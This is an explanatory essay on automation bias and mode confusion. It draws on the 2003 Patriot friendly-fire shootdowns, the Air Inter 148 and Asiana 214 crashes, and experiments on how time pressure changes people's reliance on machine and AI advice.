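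The computers usually corrected these errors themselves, according to CBS News. The number of radars may have caused the errors. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, hypothesized that batteries placed close together picked up each other's signals, according to MIT Technology Review. The computers would then have created false targets and matched some of them to real aircraft nearby. Hawley also attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference.

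After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but left the computers in automatic mode.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command later found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Unnamed sources told Riggs that several batteries appeared to be tracking the supposed missile, and that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one of the batteries, called Echo. An officer at the battalion command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Echo's computer was still in automatic mode, and two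 missiles launched.

According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the launchers prepared. He either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, that a ready launcher would fire at once. This mode confusion defeated the precaution that commanders had introduced after the Tornado shootdown, because an order that should have left time for a second look caused the battery to fire.

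According to the official summary, however, the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor and therefore ordered the battery to launch status (quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). In that version, the officer meant to fire and was wrong only about the target. Hawley knew the system and the investigators well, so his account deserves weight, but he was describing what another person was thinking. In both versions, the officer had accepted that a missile might be coming because the computers showed one.

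It is also unclear what the system was tracking. According to Central Command and Hawley's 2007 report, it mislabelled a real jet. In 2017 Hawley said instead that there was nothing where the track appeared, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for its target with its own seeker. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may be impossible to settle.

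Which checks could have worked depends on whether the system mislabelled the jet or tracked interference. If it mislabelled the jet, the page of flight data might have shown that the track was too slow for a missile, but according to Riggs, the launch came before anybody at Echo could look. The recorded speed of a track that was pure interference might have fitted a missile. Agreement between batteries would not have helped much if, as Postol suspects, the batteries were causing each other's errors.

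Officers at another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, saw White's companion jet change from an unknown aircraft into a ballistic missile on their screen. Riggs's sources say the officers had orders to launch but waited, examined the flight data and held fire. They were further from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and was free to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft.

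An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts they knew at the time that they had hit a jet. Riggs describes them as euphoric, because the screen indicated that they had destroyed a missile.

### The F-16 that fired back

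On 25 March, CBS News reports, an F-16 pilot got a signal that a radar was targeting the jet. According to *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf had apparently locked on and was preparing to fire. The pilot thought the battery was an Iraqi missile site and fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that a Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile destroyed the battery's radar dish and hurt nobody.

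The pilot's warning equipment correctly detected that a radar was tracking the jet, but the pilot misidentified whose radar it was. Other pilots had little regret about the loss of the radar. One F-16 pilot complains in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and adds that there was now one radar fewer to do it. The Army lost the radar because false alarms in the control station had made Patriot a danger to its own side.

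### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In 30 days, the system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

These numbers give the base rate of missiles, which is how common they were among all the cases examined. With a base rate this low, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the computer correctly labels all nine missiles and mislabels one friendly sortie in 1,000. It will then show 41 false missiles (41,000 divided by 1,000) along with the nine real ones, so about four in five of its 50 alarms will be wrong.

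The rate of one in 1,000 is illustrative, not a measurement. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Friendly sorties mislabelled | False missiles | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |

False alarms outnumber real ones at any error rate above about one in 4,600. Patriot crews let another six Iraqi missiles pass because they were headed where they would do no harm, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting every Iraqi missile, including those six, gives 15 real alarms and 41 false ones, which lowers the share of false alarms only a little, to 73%.

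Counting by sortie also makes the computer's task look easier than it was. There were about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimates that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made five million observations, an error rate of one in a million would have meant mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile five times.

The odds were even worse for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, against the nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly jets, so none involved a genuine anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually carry such weapons, and CBS News reports that no Iraqi aircraft were flying when the Tornado took off. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that "almost by definition" any aircraft over Iraq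 was American or British. A crew that had thought about this would have doubted any anti-radiation label.

The crews had little reason to consider that a missile symbol might be false. Their training had covered threats in general, and the Ministry of Defence found that it had not focused on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer say that he could not get the system to reproduce the false missiles for practice, so a missile symbol in the simulator generally meant a missile.

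### Why the crews believed the screen

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The main air-defence systems did not share information well, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq had to pick out a few missiles from a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning jets and more control for operators, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

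The Army Research Laboratory studied the human role in the shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked it how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation" and about the two engagements out of 11 (18%) that had been attacks on friendly aircraft.

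That 18% is a share of launches rather than alarms, so it does not contradict the four in five. Computers and crews ruled out many false missiles before anyone fired. The 18% is also based on only 11 engagements, which makes it a poor guide to the rate in another war. Two mistaken launches at friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, a rate many engineers would consider excellent, but those two launches still made up nearly a fifth of the engagements.

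Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions the Army and its contractors made over many years. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors, but no one had tested whether they could. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high" fratricide levels in tests. It also cites a later exercise in which a Patriot unit would have destroyed four F-16s had its missiles been real.

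The Army drilled Patriot crews in the steps of an engagement until they could do them quickly and without error, much as it drilled them in setting up the equipment. Instructors and commanders judged crews on the same steps, so a crew could earn a good rating without ever having to decide whether the computer was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important posts.

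Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much. This seems right, at least for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew were following their training when they trusted the label. The Army had also been warned. In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of the air-defence primer that he and two colleagues published in 2005. He recalls a senior member of the investigating team telling him that the primer had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in the war. This is Hawley's own account, but the test results also suggest that the Army had been warned.

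### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from leaving launchers in fully automatic mode. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war, and as of 2017 the Air Force still had to approve every shot.

The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It increased oversight of the decision to fire, trained crews on cases like those of 2003 and taught them how to question a label. One proposal was to move the decision from the two people in the truck to a larger team at the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

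When the Army tested new Patriot software and the larger command post around 2006, Hawley found that the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Fratricides like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. But the Army mostly ignored these problems when it asked to release the software.

Ten years later Hawley saw some of the same faults. The Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Crews in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when something unscripted happened. Hawley's position inside the Army gives his account authority, but he also advocated the training reforms that the Army did not adopt.

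### The case for firing quickly

Patriot did its main job of defending against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and called this a "substantial success". According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, when intelligence briefings were warning of chemical warheads.

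This defence is compatible with the base-rate arithmetic, because firing at every alarm can be right even when most are false, if the crew cannot tell them apart. In the illustrative case of 41 false missiles and nine real ones, if each jet carries two people, firing at everything would kill 82 of the crew's own side. Holding fire would let nine missiles through, and more people would die if each missile killed more than about nine on average. Bertuccelli says that a missed missile could kill thousands.

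Crews usually had some way to tell aircraft from missiles. Alpha Battery took the time to read a jet's flight data and did not fire on it. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably needed only to wait a little longer. A check helps only if the crew can finish it before the suspected missile would arrive, and the two shootdowns differed in this respect.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought an anti-radiation missile was heading for their radar. The F-16 pilot's attack with such a missile wrecked a radar but injured no one. Another strike could injure people, and a battery without a radar can't protect the troops behind it. Even so, the crew had much less to lose by waiting than if a chemical warhead had been falling on a camp, so the case for launching quickly at a target labeled an anti-radiation missile was weak in that war.

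The pressure to fire quickly was stronger in the case of the F/A-18, because the crew at Echo believed that a ballistic missile was about to land on them. Bertuccelli estimates that one type of Iraqi missile was in the air for only three or four minutes, and that detecting it, checking it and preparing a launcher could take 50 to 100 seconds. Commanders could have slowed the decision to fire, as the Air Force did by demanding approval for every shot. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because approval would often have come too late. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so no one learned how much harm the delay would have done.

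Hawley accepts automatic fire when many missiles arrive together, because operators who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed. But Iraq's nine missiles came over 30 days. Although each one required a quick decision, they were not the kind of mass attack the automatic mode was designed for.

The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's laboratory had recommended much the same in 2004, but by 2017 he had become more doubtful that people could do the job. Like Bainbridge, he thought it was too demanding. He wrote that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

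## Pilots who did not know what their autopilot was doing

The officer who ordered a Patriot battery's launchers to ready in 2003 may have forgotten that the computer would then fire by itself. Airline pilots also experience this kind of mode confusion, and researchers have studied it far more closely in cockpits. An autopilot has many modes, each controlling height, direction or speed in its own way.

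### The same two digits

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, was descending through cloud towards Strasbourg in France. It hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The pilots set the descent by turning a knob beside a small window. The same knob set a slope in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The window showed a slope of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", without the last two zeros. A separate button switched between the modes, and the letters that identified the current mode were a third of the size of the digits.

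An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about 14,000 feet a minute. On a 3.3-degree slope, it descends about 58 feet for every 1,000 feet it flies, or roughly 800 feet a minute. With the same two digits entered in the other mode, it would descend four times as fast.

The captain had calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while briefing the co-pilot. Flight 148 then began its descent in the right place but at 3,300 feet a minute, and crashed just under a minute later. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The airline's procedure required pilots to switch out of that mode before the final turn. The captain may have delayed the switch because the air traffic controller was giving compass headings, which were easier to follow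 in that mode.

Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. The vertical speed display turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer to follow the autopilot's current commands, looked normal because the aircraft was following those commands exactly.

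Nothing had recorded what the window showed, so the inquiry could not prove what went wrong. It considered human error "quite probable". The captain may have forgotten to switch modes, or pressed an identical button next to the knob by mistake. The captain may instead have meant to use vertical speed and dialled the number from the briefing out of habit, which would be a slip rather than mode confusion. The inquiry considered an equipment fault very improbable, although another aircraft's panel had three times sent the autopilot a different value from the one the pilot selected.

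The inquiry criticised the crew for barely checking each other's work. The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 hours and the co-pilot for only 61. The inquiry also criticised the design. Airbus taught pilots to confirm every setting on the main flight display, which did not show the selected descent rate or angle. At least two crews in other countries had already confused the same two modes, and neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities had heard about it.

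### Losing automatic speed control at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The crew had been relying on the autothrottle, which moves the throttles to hold a chosen speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced how they lost this protection. The summary of the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the sequence:

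1. The aircraft was too high, and the flying pilot selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down.
2. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started to climb.
3. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.
4. In that mode, pulling the throttles back put the autothrottle into HOLD, where it no longer controls speed.
5. The pilot pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended with its engines idling.

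None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. As the aircraft slowed and descended, it briefly passed through the correct speed and height, at about the point where crews usually judge whether an approach is stable. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these readings "deceptive" because the speed was still falling fast. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was too low and slow to do so.

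The NTSB found that the flying pilot, who was still training on the 777, misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It listed the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" among the probable causes. It also blamed the complexity of the two systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described well enough.

Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The crew had also managed the descent badly, and they could have seen the falling speed on their main displays without knowing anything about HOLD. But a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it.

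### What experienced pilots got wrong

Both crews included pilots who were new to the aircraft, so mode confusion might be a beginner's problem. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested this on Boeing 737-300 pilots. They studied the flight management system, the group of computers and controls pilots use to tell the autopilot what to do.

Researchers first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Experience with similar aircraft seemed to help. Among the 19 pilots who had previously flown another highly automated aircraft, 11% reported modes they did not understand,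 compared with 54% of those who had not.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Most handled the routine tasks without difficulty. They did much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations or what the system would do next.

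| What the researchers asked | Pilots who knew, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Which mode labels would appear during take-off | 5 |
| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |
| How the system holds its speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 |

A wrong answer to the first question has the most serious consequences. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would think to do so if they did not expect the throttles to move.

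The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. A few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

These results probably overstate how often pilots would get into trouble on a real flight. Each participant made the decisions without a second pilot's help, and the researchers had chosen situations they expected to be difficult. Because such situations are rare in ordinary flying, though, pilots can go for years without discovering what they don't know. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

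### Modes that change without a command

Mode errors are easier to understand on a simple device such as a word processor, which changes mode only in response to the user's input, even if that input is a mistake. The flight management system can also make indirect mode transitions, which are mode changes the pilot did not request.

Some automatic mode transitions happen when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a chosen altitude, and others protect the aircraft. Suppose a pilot orders a climb so steep that the aircraft starts to lose speed. The system abandons the ordered rate of climb and switches to a mode that maintains a safe speed, so the rate may change sharply although nobody has touched the controls. Pilots in the survey described 28 surprises involving these transitions, most of them caused by this protection. In the simulator study, five of the 14 experienced pilots and all six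 trainees could not correctly predict what would happen if they ordered too steep a climb.

Designers cannot simply remove these transitions. A system that kept climbing at the ordered rate would be more predictable, but the aircraft might stall.

In a third type, the pilot does something whose effect depends on the state of the system at that moment. This is how the Asiana pilot lost automatic speed control. Sarter and Woods give an earlier example, the crash of an A320 at Bangalore, India. In their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude and unknowingly put the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot could maintain the aircraft's speed only by descending steeply. The crew realised this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

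### How a simple mental model gives the wrong answer

The Bangalore example can be drawn as a small state diagram, which shows the states a machine can be in and what each input does in each state. Here the input is turning the altitude knob to a lower number.

| State of the autopilot | What it does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Descending, more than 200 feet from the chosen altitude | Stores the new altitude and stays in the same mode | The same |
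| Levelling off, within 200 feet of the chosen altitude | Switches to OPEN DESCENT, with the engines at idle | Stores the new altitude and stays in the same mode |

The autopilot has two states here, but the pilot's mental model has only one, "descending". The model is correct whenever the aircraft is more than 200 feet from its chosen altitude, so a pilot could use it successfully on many flights and become more confident in it each time.

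Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher who studied how pilots use automation, and his colleague Michael Heymann turned this idea into a formal test. They draw the machine and the user's mental model of it as two state diagrams, feed both the same inputs and look for any point where the state the user expects does not match the machine's actual state.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to automate a similar comparison. He tested it on a known autopilot surprise in the MD-88 airliner. As the aircraft nears its chosen altitude, the autopilot begins to level off. If the pilot adjusts the rate of climb at that moment, the autopilot cancels the levelling off, and the aircraft climbs past the chosen altitude. The model checker found a sequence of this sort using only the two descriptions.

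A designer could run such a check before anyone flies the aircraft, but it will miss some surprises. It compares the machine with one assumed mental model, and real pilots may have different ones.

### Approving one action and getting another

Mode confusion can make a human check fail even when the person is paying attention to the decision. If the captain of Flight 148 forgot to switch modes, he correctly chose a slope of 3.3 degrees and gave the order. The autopilot acted only after that order, as management by consent requires, but it carried out a different action from the one he intended.

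The captain's plan was sound, and the error was in how the autopilot used the number. Rechecking the plan would therefore not have revealed the mistake. Being more sceptical of the autopilot's advice would not have helped either, because it had not given any. The crew of the Vincennes may have had a similar problem in 1988, when someone seems to have asked about a track number that the computer had given to another aircraft.

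A request for confirmation would have helped only if it described the action in terms the captain could compare with his intention. He might well have approved "Descend at 33?", but "Descend at 3,300 feet a minute?" would have given him a reason to stop. The same applies to other machines whose response to an order depends on a setting, including AI agents with several permission modes.

Approval is even less effective against indirect transitions. A pilot may approve a whole flight path in advance, and the system then changes mode many times along the way without further approval. The pilot has to notice a wrong change to correct it, so the rest of the flight is management by exception.

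### Automation and safety overall

Accident reports describe the flights on which automation contributed to a crash, but not those on which it prevented one. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said after the Asiana investigation that "automation has made aviation safer", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB*. He also thought the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand.

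Ground proximity warning systems sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required them on large American airliners after a crash in 1974. Before airlines installed the system, the United States averaged 2.8 crashes a year in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a review of the Air Inter accident. The average then fell to about one every two years through 1989.

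These figures show the value of automation that warns pilots, but not whether automation that flies the aircraft has made flying safer, even though cockpits usually have both.

Flight 148 had no such warning system. France did not require one, and Air Inter had chosen not to install one after early versions gave many false alarms in trials. The French investigators thought the crew would very likely have responded to a warning if they had also had suitable procedures, but did not conclude that it would have saved the aircraft.

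### Changes to displays and training

After the accident, Airbus changed the window to show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", so the two settings looked different without pilots having to be more vigilant. The French inquiry had also recommended showing the selected rate or angle on the main flight display, and the FAA says the A320's display includes it. France made ground proximity warnings compulsory for large airliners. FlightGlobal reports that a French court later tried several people over the crash and acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the aircraft's design.

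Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who each had fewer than 300 hours on the A320. That rule would have kept the crew of Flight 148 from flying together, but it would do less about the gaps in understanding that Sarter and Woods found in pilots with 1,000 hours. Sarter and Woods recommended that training continue after pilots qualify, and that it cover how the modes fit together as well as the steps for common tasks. They also wanted displays that make the system's current and future behaviour easier to follow.

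More than 20 years after those studies began, the NTSB was still asking for similar improvements. It issued 27 recommendations after the Asiana crash, 15 of them to the FAA. NTSB (2014) urged Asiana to let its pilots fly more by hand, in training and on ordinary flights. Bainbridge had recommended regular manual practice for plant operators in 1983, mainly to maintain their skill at the controls. Pilots used to controlling speed by hand may also notice sooner when the autothrottle has stopped doing it.

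## Experiments on machine recommendations under time pressure

The autopilots in these accidents carried out orders, whereas the Patriot computers in 2003 gave advice in the form of a label. The crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to check that label. An inquiry cannot test whether more time would have helped, but an experimenter can give people the same faulty advice and vary how long they have to check it. In most of the recent experiments, people rely somewhat more on the machine when time is short. How much more seems to depend on whether they see the advice before forming their own view, and relying more is not always a mistake.

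### Ten seconds to read a tissue sample

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and much less accurate on the rest.

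The researchers scored reliance by how far a person's second estimate moved towards the AI's. Someone who estimated 20% alone and 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

The countdown did not make people abandon correct answers more often. One DNA test works only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often wrong advice moved someone's estimate from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

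The rise in reliance is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their answer even without AI. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which alone could raise the reliance score. The AI did help on average. The countdown raised the typical error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

### Whose answer comes first

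*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect. In the experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle showed the patient's symptoms and a set of rules, so participants had everything they needed to check the AI's advice. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that still worked 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants saw a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per patient. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working.

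Some participants saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the table, a second-best medicine earns half marks for accuracy, and the last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Agreed with poor advice |
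|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 s | n/a |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 s | n/a |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | No | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Advice after own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

The timer raised agreement with poor advice by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice before answering. When they answered first, agreement rose by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

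Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people start from the first answer they consider and adjust away from it, but stop too soon when hurried. This would also explain an earlier result they describe, from Cao and colleagues, who asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they had started from their own answer.

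In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. An automated aid reduced the harm that the shorter limit did to their performance, but only when its advice came after they had made their own assessment.

A Patriot screen shows the operator the computer's label first. Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the label might make the check more independent, but it takes time. In the alien puzzles, it added 14 seconds to each decision under the timer, about a quarter of the minute that the Patriot crew may have had before firing on the Tornado.

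An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that hurrying can become a habit. Each of 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Agreement with poor advice barely differed, at 56% with the timer and 51% without it. After a block with the timer, participants kept working quickly without it, so the researchers gave the timer to only half the participants in the main experiment.

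*Offloading Score* (2026) assumes, rather than tests, that people rely more on AI tools under time pressure. It introduces a measure of this reliance and tries it on people building web applications in either one hour or four. It treats higher scores under the shorter limit as evidence that the measure is valid. Cao's results, however, show that time pressure can reduce reliance.

### When following the machine makes sense

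The timer also made people worse at the puzzles when they worked alone. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, while the AI's stayed at 70%. A person who knows this has good reason to defer to the AI more when timed.

Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that the person and the machine make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *h* be the person's chance of being right and *m* the machine's. The chance that the machine is the one that is right is then

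*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and a machine make errors independently. If the machine is right 70% of the time and the person 66%, the machine is right in 55% of their disagreements, barely better than chance. If time pressure lowers the person's accuracy to 51%, that figure rises to 69%. The real puzzles had five possible answers, so these figures only illustrate the point, but the results fit. The timer lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points without advice and by only three with it.

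Time pressure can improve decisions when people have a highly reliable automated aid. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore such an aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People under time pressure followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes a similar benefit in a simulated drone search for targets.

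Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their two experiments, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Deferring more to a machine helps only if people would otherwise have overruled one that is better than they are. It does not help in the cases human checks are meant to catch, where the machine is wrong and a little more evidence would show it.

### What people stop looking at

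A shorter time limit can also stop people from finding that evidence. Participants in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. The researchers measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Time pressure lowered both rates. People seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more deferential, because more deference would have raised the first rate.

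Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each X-ray image people searched. They hid the image after a brief glimpse, and 45 novices had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. The participants had five or ten seconds to decide whether the bag held a gun or a knife, and in half the trials they first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. People with five seconds uncovered less of the bags that held no weapon than people with ten. This makes sense because a searcher can stop after finding a weapon but has to search the whole bag to be sure there isn't one.

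People may also stop looking when they have enough time. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

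The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same amount of time, so lack of time cannot explain the difference. The students with the aid had stopped checking the gauges closely, so they made omission errors, meaning they missed events the aid did not announce.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average the students followed 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not seem to explain why they followed it. However, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made. Despite these errors, the students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those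 without it.

Skitka's design shows how an aid affects people's attention, but everyone had the same time limit. Separating the two effects of a shorter limit requires an unaided group at each limit, to measure how far people's own accuracy falls, and a record of what people examined before deciding. Swaroop and Rosbach measured unaided accuracy but not what people examined. The luggage experiment with the hidden images comes closest to meeting both requirements, since it varied the time and the aid and recorded how much people looked at. Varying the aid's reliability would also help, because someone who defers for good reasons should follow a poor aid less than a good one, however short the time.

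### Targeting tasks

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* describes an MIT experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues in which sixteen participants, mostly students, planned missile strikes. They had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or by using a program that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds that participants used the program doubled, and their performance did not change significantly.

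The participant who scored best under time pressure considered the program's plan good enough, accepted it and then improved one detail. Other participants said afterwards that they should have used the program but had felt too rushed to think of it. Time pressure can therefore make people neglect a useful machine as well as rely on it.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but they report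 no effect of either the AI or the time limit on the rate of attack.

That is weak evidence that the officers resisted the AI's influence, because if the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes holding fire, they could have followed it more often without attacking more often. Their ratings of how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice and from 73 to 71 under the shorter time limit. The researchers connect the second drop with overreliance, but people may feel less responsible for any rushed decision.

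Salatino and colleagues also describe a more direct test, which Tatasciore and Loft published in 2024. Participants accepted or rejected a machine's advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

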